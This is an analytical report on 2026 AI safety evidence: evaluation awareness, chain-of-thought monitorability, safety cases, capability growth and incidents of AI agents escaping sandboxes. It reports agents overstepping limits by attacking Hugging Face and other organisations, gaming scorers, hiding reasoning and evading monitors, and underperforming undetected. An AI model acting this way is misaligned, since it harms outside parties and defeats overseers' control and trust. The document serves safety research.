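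A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also weaken alarming results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its authorised scope in simulated hacking exercises. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the setting was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the setting is simulated, the finding is much less worrying. But the institute points out that other companies' models have wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before acting out of scope. The institute was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the results.

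More than one company faces this problem. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out research priorities and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It calls capabilities and behaviours that undermine control, including evaluation awareness, a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

### What a model's written reasoning can show

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Monitoring these steps can help when a model's actions alone are unclear. For example, if a model does badly on a test of dangerous skills, its chain of thought may show whether it lacked the skills or failed on purpose.

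Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only as long as the model needs to write down the reasoning that matters and does so honestly. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile".

Researchers measure monitorability by having a model do tasks whose true outcome they know, then asking a second model, the monitor, to work out what happened. OpenAI's score combines the share of bad cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears. Both are necessary because a monitor that flagged everything would catch every bad case but be useless.

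By this measure, Astra's chain of thought is less informative than Sol's at most lengths. Much of the decline comes from Astra writing shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none. The gap narrows when both models write at length, but it persists in two of the test settings. In one of these, the researchers added a hint to health questions. The hint changed Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning as if it had reached them independently, without mentioning the hint.

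Monitors that saw only a model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but this is only somewhat encouraging. In one setting, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored as more monitorable because it hid them more clumsily. OpenAI notes that Astra's intent to conceal was no lower than Sol's.

Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning. The UK institute's tests suggest that its time horizon when working this way may have grown about tenfold. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Astra also has far more control over the reasoning it does write. When OpenAI told it to alternate capital and small letters throughout its reasoning, it did so and still got the right answer. That skill is harmless in itself, but it suggests that the model could shape its reasoning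 for other purposes.

OpenAI tested this by instructing Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent alert in sabotage exercises. A specialised monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught nearly everything. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, so the danger may be greatest for tasks that need little reasoning.

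OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) emphasises that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. That is a fair reason to be less alarmed, but the system card also reports some cases in which Astra tried to evade monitoring merely because it was aware of being monitored.

However, the two halves of OpenAI's argument aren't fully independent. OpenAI based its misalignment ratings for the coding simulation on the models' chains of thought, so if Astra's reasoning reveals less, it will receive fewer flags for the same behaviour. Suppose the monitor is half as likely to catch serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol. Astra's 34 flags would then be equivalent to 68 for Sol, which received 73, and the improvement would almost disappear. There is no evidence that detection fell that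 far, and this problem doesn't affect the honeypot result. But a developer can't use low ratings as strong evidence of good behaviour when the monitoring behind them is becoming less reliable.

One possible cause of the decline is training that rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, which could teach a model to write what its graders like. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several earlier models. It found "no clear reductions" in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by an outside reviewer at the safety group Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis and adds that Anthropic had made the same mistake. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training involved no significant direct pressure of this kind. It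 is still investigating why the model's control over its reasoning increased during training, and whether future training can reverse that increase.

### Looking inside, and asking outsiders

Interpretability research tries to read a model's internal workings, so it could in principle avoid relying on what the model writes. One simple tool is the activation probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in the numbers inside a model as it runs. Given examples of a model lying and telling the truth, a probe may learn to distinguish them. This depends on having the right examples, because a probe that works on lies researchers asked for may miss lies the model produces without being asked. Nobody can check whether it misses them without another way to know when the model is lying.

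OpenAI already uses probes in its defences. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which probes look for suspicious patterns, AI reviewers read the reasoning and actions, and AI investigators study the full record to decide whether a human should step in.

OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through this system. It alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the sealed environment that was supposed to contain them), and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying that incident, so it should do well on it. A real escape in September was a better test. Containment failed again when a configuration error let a model in training reach the live internet. The system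 flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is good evidence that OpenAI can now detect at least some escapes quickly.

Outside audits address a different weakness, the developer's commercial interest in a good result. The institute and Apollo both designed their own tests and published conclusions less flattering than OpenAI's launch announcement. But both depended on OpenAI for access. Apollo had access to Astra's reasoning for two days and no access to Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

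Auditors also have to examine the AI systems used to check other AI systems. OpenAI used Sol as the monitor in its monitorability tests, and used its earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking model to look for signs that a model was tailoring its behavior to its graders. Some use of AI is unavoidable because human reviewers can't closely read tens of thousands of records. Bengio and colleagues warn that when AI systems oversee other AI systems, the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the oversight, and they call for priority research into ways to do so. If the monitor and the model come from the same company and share a blind spot, running the monitor more often won't reveal it.

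### What a safety case adds

A safety case has to explain why anyone should conclude that a system is safe, which test results alone don't do. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace them to other safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as a way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to build or release. The developer has to make the argument, and critics can challenge each step.

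On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It covers reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward, and not the later use of the model by staff or customers. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the technical part of the guidelines rests on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under these headings, OpenAI recommends that developers

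- review training data and penalise models for cheating or attacking the test environment;
- track evaluation awareness and set levels at which it blocks further progress;
- keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought;
- attack their own sandboxes, using models from the current training run, to find gaps;
- store records of what agents did so that nobody can alter them afterwards;
- monitor runs live, with alerts that reach a person and pause a run automatically.

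In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi lists the organisational requirements, which include written dissents before a run starts; approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist; the ability to pause or roll back a model; an account of the remaining risks; and public disclosure afterwards.

A simple safety case for a training run might claim that the run won't seriously harm anyone outside the company. Three claims could support this: the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful, it couldn't get out if it tried, and someone would stop it in time if it did get out. If the evidence suggests that each protection fails 1 time in 100, and the failures are independent, all three would fail together once in a million runs.

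The weak point is the assumption that the protections fail independently. A model that becomes good enough at hacking to find a hole in the sandbox may also be better at avoiding the monitor. If it has learned to behave well only during tests, it may pass the alignment checks too. Astra is better than Sol at hacking and harder to monitor, so a safety case for a model like it would need to argue explicitly that one cause can't defeat several protections. If one cause can, the true risk could be much closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in a million.

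OpenAI does not claim to have reached the standard of aviation or nuclear power. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and cites the new behaviour that emerges at each level of capability. thezvi considers the list far better than current practice but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on an enumeration of risks, and the failures in OpenAI's July model support that worry. He would also count a harmful attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This seems right, because good containment could otherwise hide the model's steadily worsening behaviour until the containment failed.

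OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process by November 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The document also states that during research the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Its current argument that training is safe rests mostly on containment and only partly on the model's alignment. That may be adequate for a sealed training run, but containment helps much less once millions of people are using the model on their own computers.

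### The evidence that would count most

The most persuasive evidence would probably come from tests with planted faults, as in country A. Independent examiners would secretly give some models a harmful tendency, train them to conceal it, and mix them with ordinary models. The developer's inspectors would then have to identify the altered models.

A good result on planted faults would be informative because the examiners know the right answers. If inspectors find all of 60 independent planted faults, without accusing many ordinary models, the rule of three gives the examiners 95% confidence that the inspectors miss no more than about 5% of faults of that kind. To provide evidence about the direction of AI development, inspectors would have to repeat this result as models improve, including with models that recognise tests and control their own reasoning. A developer whose inspectors were falling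 behind would be unlikely to achieve this over several generations of models.

The test would give far stronger evidence than any number of passes on tests that a model can recognise, but it would still have limits. Faults that people plant may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training, so examiners would need to vary the planted faults widely and check the results against problems found later in real use. A 5% miss rate might also be too high for the most dangerous systems.

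OpenAI's sabotage exercises come fairly close to the kind of evidence that would show AI systems are safe. The company told Astra to carry out a hidden harmful task alongside a real one, then checked whether its monitors detected it. The specialised monitor with full access did very well, but OpenAI's production monitors did less well, and OpenAI both set the harmful tasks and looked for them. Astra was also better than its predecessor, Sol, at evading monitors that read only the reasoning.

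InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to show adequate safeguards as a condition of further progress whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. At the first level, the focus would be monitorability. OpenAI bases the proposal on its own finding that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. No developer appears to have published results showing the opposite from planted-fault tests run by outsiders and repeated over several generations of frontier models.

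## Is AI capability growing at a dangerous pace?

Inspectors need time to find a fault in an AI system, and developers need time to fix it. Suppose finding and fixing a fault takes six months, and a company releases a new generation of models once a year. The fix is ready well before the next generation arrives. If progress became ten times faster, a new generation would arrive about every five weeks, and the company would have released five more generations by the time it fixed the first fault.

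*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "adaptation lag". It notes that government institutes were testing models only before public release, so a rapid advance inside a company could take the government by surprise.

Speed can also help threats more than defences. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI might accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Attackers and defenders are more evenly matched in hacking, where both can work at the speed of AI. The paper has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose employers would be subject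 to the rules it proposes.

### How AI could speed up its own development

Developers can use a model to find better ways of training models. The better methods produce a more capable model, which can do more of the research. This loop needs only software, so it can run much faster than one that depends on building chip factories. Chan and colleagues call it an "intelligence explosion" when AI compresses years of progress into months or less.

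When AI helps build better AI, progress accelerates only if AI adds research effort faster than discoveries get harder. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, yet maintaining the same rate of hardware progress has taken more and more researchers.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which triples when a developer can train an equally capable model with a third of the computation. They then ask how much faster researchers would make further improvements if efficiency rose by 1% while the number of people and chips stayed the same:

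total effect = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discovery)

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The direct effect is how much past discoveries make later ones easier or harder. The part in brackets is the loop through AI. If the total is below 1, growth fades unless the company adds people or chips. If it is above 1, growth speeds up even without adding them, which Cunningham and colleagues call "self-sustaining acceleration".

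The clearest confirmation would be research output growing faster than human effort and computing power can explain. Suppose efficiency has tripled each year while staff and computing also tripled. If efficiency then grew ninefold in one year with the same growth in staff and computing, AI doing research would be the obvious candidate to explain the extra factor of three.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires that the improvements from one cycle of AI research add to the capacity for the next, so a rising share of research done by AI would not be enough to show a strong feedback loop. Evidence against such a loop would include progress slowing whenever growth in computing slows, or new models adding less and less to what researchers achieve.

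Growing budgets could also drive progress too fast for inspectors to keep up with, even without a feedback loop. But a government could expect that progress to slow when money or electricity ran short.

### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of pace is METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. METR uses about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. It times skilled people on each task, or has a researcher estimate the time if no one has completed it. Each model typically attempts each task eight times.

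METR then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

METR's time horizon estimate rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019.

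Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

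The 50% horizon doubled between the last two models, but the 80% horizon rose by only four minutes. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it would care more about the 80% horizon. The intervals are too wide to be sure that the two measures diverged.

METR warns that readings above about 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) explains why in a March note on its modelling assumptions. No task is longer than 30 hours, and even after an expansion in January, only 31 were estimated to take people eight hours or more. Once a model completes most of these, there are few tasks left that it fails, so the result increasingly depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

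In the note, METR's researcher changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes in the Opus 4.6 data to a success. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which lengthened the estimated horizon.

Time-horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. Leaving out the public tasks cuts the Opus 4.6 estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of AI research tasks among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. Errors in the human completion times probably inflate the longest estimates further. One rough correction would lower them by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

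The trend holds despite these problems. The published figures from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 imply a doubling roughly every four and a half months, or about every five months if we use the lower reading of 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6. Errors of a factor of two make it hard to rank recent models, but they are too small to explain a rise of more than a hundredfold.

They matter more for forecasts. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could do months-long research projects by mid-2028. If task length starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every four months, it would reach about 1,500 hours by June 2028, or roughly nine months of full-time work. If it went back to doubling every seven months, it would reach about 190 hours, or just over one month. Both figures are far longer than METR's longest task.

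METR doesn't build frontier models, so its measurements are an outside check on the developers. It publishes its data and analysis code, so others can redo the calculations, but about 85% of the tasks are private, so few people could repeat the tests. Because the trend measures only capability, it is only weak evidence for whether AI development is on a safe or a dangerous track.

METR's measurements have also fallen behind the models. When Metavert read METR's data file on 6 October 2026, the last logged update was from 8 May, four months before GPT-6 Astra came out. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR may delay measurements or skip some releases because of limited capacity.

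A different test does cover Astra, and its result is more worrying. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task the model can do without writing out its reasoning. The forum post puts Astra's 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The Astra estimate is rough because the model is also close to the limit of this test suite. But growth in this ability is a sign of dangerous development, because it weakens chain-of-thought monitoring.

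### How much AI research does AI already do?

Anthropic's index of research automation estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work on its own under high-level human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues date the under-1% figure to March, which would make the rise slightly steeper.

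Anthropic produced the index and used its own models to make the ratings. There is no published outside check.

Anthropic has also found no sustained twofold acceleration that it can attribute to AI. This is compatible with the 26% figure, because if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, the speed-up would be only about 1.35 times. Claude also helps with the other work, so the true effect could be larger. Still, the finding is evidence against an explosion being under way in mid-2026, and Anthropic had little commercial reason to play down its product.

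Other measures vary widely:

- AI's share of the code that Anthropic approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.
- The number of lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- Technical workers surveyed by METR reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times.
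- In choosing the next step in a research project, Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models.
- The share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to running coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

Lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, since a program can be longer without being better. Self-reports are also weak evidence. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and a 2025 trial found that AI made software engineers less productive. OpenAI's spending is better evidence of what the company believes, because computing power used to run coding models isn't available for other experiments. But spending doesn't measure how much the research produced.

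AI systems also still fail at parts of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 can't complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people finish in hours or days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that no system can yet design and develop its successor by itself, and that this outcome is possible but not inevitable.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

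Cunningham and colleagues try to put numbers into their condition. They rewrite it as

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They set the return to research at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the index. The middle term, the proportional gain in research productivity from one extra point, would therefore have to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

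They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If Anthropic's engineers now work four times as fast, each of those points has multiplied their productivity by about 1.09. On these figures, the loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be.

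This is mildly reassuring, but it is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. On the extreme assumption that the whole fourfold improvement came from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. If the true improvement is only twofold, the top of METR's survey range, the same assumption gives only 9%. The answer therefore depends heavily on a staff survey, which was about Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8.

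The threshold is uncertain too. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. Those values would put the threshold between 8% and 13% per point, a range that includes the estimate of 9%. The comparison is rough because Ho and Whitfill count only researchers, while Cunningham and colleagues also include computing. The higher returns may also be too high, because computing grew rapidly in the years they cover and may have caused some of the progress credited to researchers.

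Chan and colleagues also conclude that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They base this on Cunningham and colleagues, so it isn't an independent finding.

In a July 2026 note, two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as very loose and intended as a first draft. The METR (2026) note adds that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". The companies have better data. Outsiders have no figures for how research budgets are split between people, experiments and AI labour, and can only guess how much computing power went into recent models.

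Chan and colleagues also calculate how many researchers AI might equal if it did all the research. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses about 500,000 to do work that takes a researcher a day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, or 2 to 200 million allowing for error, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

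In their model, efficiency takes 4.5 months to double the first time. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so the second takes about 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times faster than today, and the inspectors in the opening example would be five generations behind.

The calculation leaves out several obstacles. For example, researchers may need more computing power for experiments as models grow. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data would rule out a software-only explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to models. They don't know whether experiments have to grow that much, because developers can sometimes predict the results of large training runs from very small ones.

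AI may also improve only part of the process. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computation. If AI eliminated nearly all the computation in one step, the total would only halve, and progress would then stall until AI could improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They think AI will probably help most where results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster.

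Time is another limit, since large training runs can take three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can't head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time for each turn of the loop quickly approaches zero. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are less sceptical in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce such growth within six years.

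Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. That would be enough to overwhelm inspectors who need six months to do their work, so a government doesn't need to know which of them is right about infinite growth.

Forecasts of this acceleration differ as widely as the models. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further in November with an update whose title, as cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), gives 2027 as the expected date of the explosion.

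The evidence on automation moderately favours the dangerous track. AI's share of the work is rising fast, and outsiders can't measure the quantities that matter most. But a strong feedback loop should accelerate output, and no one has yet shown that this is happening. Chan and colleagues themselves describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady.

Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrived in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time. That seems right, because if progress sped up tenfold, ten years' worth at the old pace might happen before the next yearly review.

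### Are models giving attackers new abilities?

Faster research matters to the public partly because attackers could use the results. The UK AI Security Institute tests models' hacking ability on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack through a series of steps, and counts how many attempts succeed from start to finish. This is more informative than a quiz about hacking, since a model may correctly answer questions about every technique and still fail to combine them.

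A success rate estimated from a few attempts is imprecise. If a model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even 7% might be enough for a criminal, who would need only about 32 attempts to have a 90% chance of at least one success. But defenders of a real network might notice the early failures and shut the attacker out, in which case success on an undefended test range would overstate the danger.

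The institute is independent of the developers, but its range measures only how well AI can attack. Whether rising success rates indicate dangerous development depends on how quickly organisations repair known flaws, so a government would need figures on repair times as well.

The best direct evidence on biology is a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Of those with help from AI models, 5.2% completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. This is evidence that AI development is on the safe track, and random assignment makes it harder to dismiss than a model's score on a written test.

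The trial is only weak evidence about how AI affects novices. The completion rates correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI lowering the completion rate almost to zero or roughly doubling it. The trial is even weaker evidence about trained biologists, who might have the practical skills that novices lack and need help only with planning.

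The trial also used models from mid-2025. GPT-5, released that August, had a time horizon of about three and a half hours on METR's tasks, compared with about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released six months later. The trial therefore can't show that today's models are equally unhelpful, although longer time horizons in software don't necessarily mean better laboratory advice. No randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published.

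## What do the incidents of 2026 show?

Most tests of dangerous abilities measure what a model can do when asked. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) calls the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

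### What the agents had to do

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves success. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability.

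Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the exercises. These made up 22% of all the exercises but 93% of those that the agents discussed with each other. Some agents had enough budget to work for days, and those stuck on an impossible exercise kept looking for other ways to pass.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

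### What the investigators concluded about motive

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an improvised message board inside one of OpenAI's internal software services. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

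Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. The agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred from it that such a scorer would check how they got the flag for each exercise. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets, but within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise.

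The agents broke into a company to get round such a check, but OpenAI wasn't using one. They could have had a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

The evidence on motive is good but not conclusive. An AI tool classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that about 60% mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. OpenAI's report still describes the agents as looking for solutions. The distinction matters because an agent that learns to deceive a scorer could undermine every test that uses that scorer, whereas stealing answers is cheating on a single test.

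Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering (tricking people to gain access). But over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

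Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. The records were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. But they saw the agents' unredacted reasoning and published several findings that embarrass OpenAI.

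### The damage, and how the attack ended

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They took passwords and keys, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator access to one group of machines. They also misused a customer's account at one outside service and a customer's application at another. They broke further into OpenAI's own research systems as well.

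The only customer content the agents reached at Hugging Face was five datasets that appeared linked to hacking exercises, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. None of these accounts reports an injury.

OpenAI's report shows that staff had several chances to notice the problem earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin leaving each other notes. Around 26 May, an internal team sees one using a message board and sees instances of forbidden internet access. |
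| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and decide that the run need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic crashes the shared service. Staff find that agents had taken administrator control of it, take it offline and fix the flaw. |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the exercises. Within a day, agents find a different way to communicate and another route to the internet. |
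| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which shuts them out on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about other activity leads OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials. It stops the exercises and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |

The victim therefore stopped the attack before the developer knew about it. Fortune points out that OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. By 25 July, the company had stopped all training and use of the research model.

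Luck may also have played a part. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them, but do not know what it was. Most of the attackers had already stopped running before Hugging Face shut out the rest.

### Other cases in 2026

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). The breaches happened in misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

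These breaches may differ from the Hugging Face attack in that the models could have mistaken real companies for part of a simulation. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* reports that in some of the year's cases, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error left a route to the internet open. That would not excuse the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since many wrote that it was out of bounds.

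Meta had a similar case that summer. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five cases in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta escaped a test environment and reached outside organisations. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at all three developers involved the same outside testing company.

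Outsiders found some cases before any company disclosed them. Reuters reported in September that thousands of agents, which researchers believed were OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers then found more such sites.

More cases came to light in the autumn:

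- **Gemini:** In October, the research company Trajectory Labs told about 40 agents to get the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that the agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath benchmark, and posed as its staff. When the researchers moved them to a copy of the site, some found their way back to the real one. Trajectory Labs said that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch could not confirm.
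- **Muse:** Meta employees complained in more than 24 internal posts that the company's Muse agent had done things they hadn't asked for. In one case it read a private message in the encrypted app Signal, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. Meta called these isolated incidents and attributed several of them to hallucinations, meaning false statements by the model.
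- **Grok Bot:** The security company NewCore said that two of xAI's agents tried 31 times in five days to open employees' accounts. One owner had told the agent four times not to act on its own. The agents didn't get in, and NewCore sells protection against such agents, so it has an interest in the story.
- **OpenAI:** On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. Its complaint cites incidents involving Australian government websites, the Wikimedia Foundation and a software library. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control, of which it had made 27 public. No court has tested these claims.

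California's complaint also adds to OpenAI's account of an escape on 20 September, apparently the one its new monitoring system caught within 15 minutes. The state alleges that the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If that is right, OpenAI now detects escapes far faster than in July but still takes too long to stop them.

### What happened in controlled tests

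Unlike a list of incidents, a test also counts the runs that went well, so it can give a failure rate. Cross reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could be from about 4% to 14%. That rate is far too high for a system with internet access, but it doesn't apply to ordinary use, in which people rarely ask an agent to hack anything.

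The institute also tested whether GPT-6 Astra attacks only its assigned targets. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that its victims rely on. The attacks were simulated, and OpenAI's hacking safeguards were switched off.

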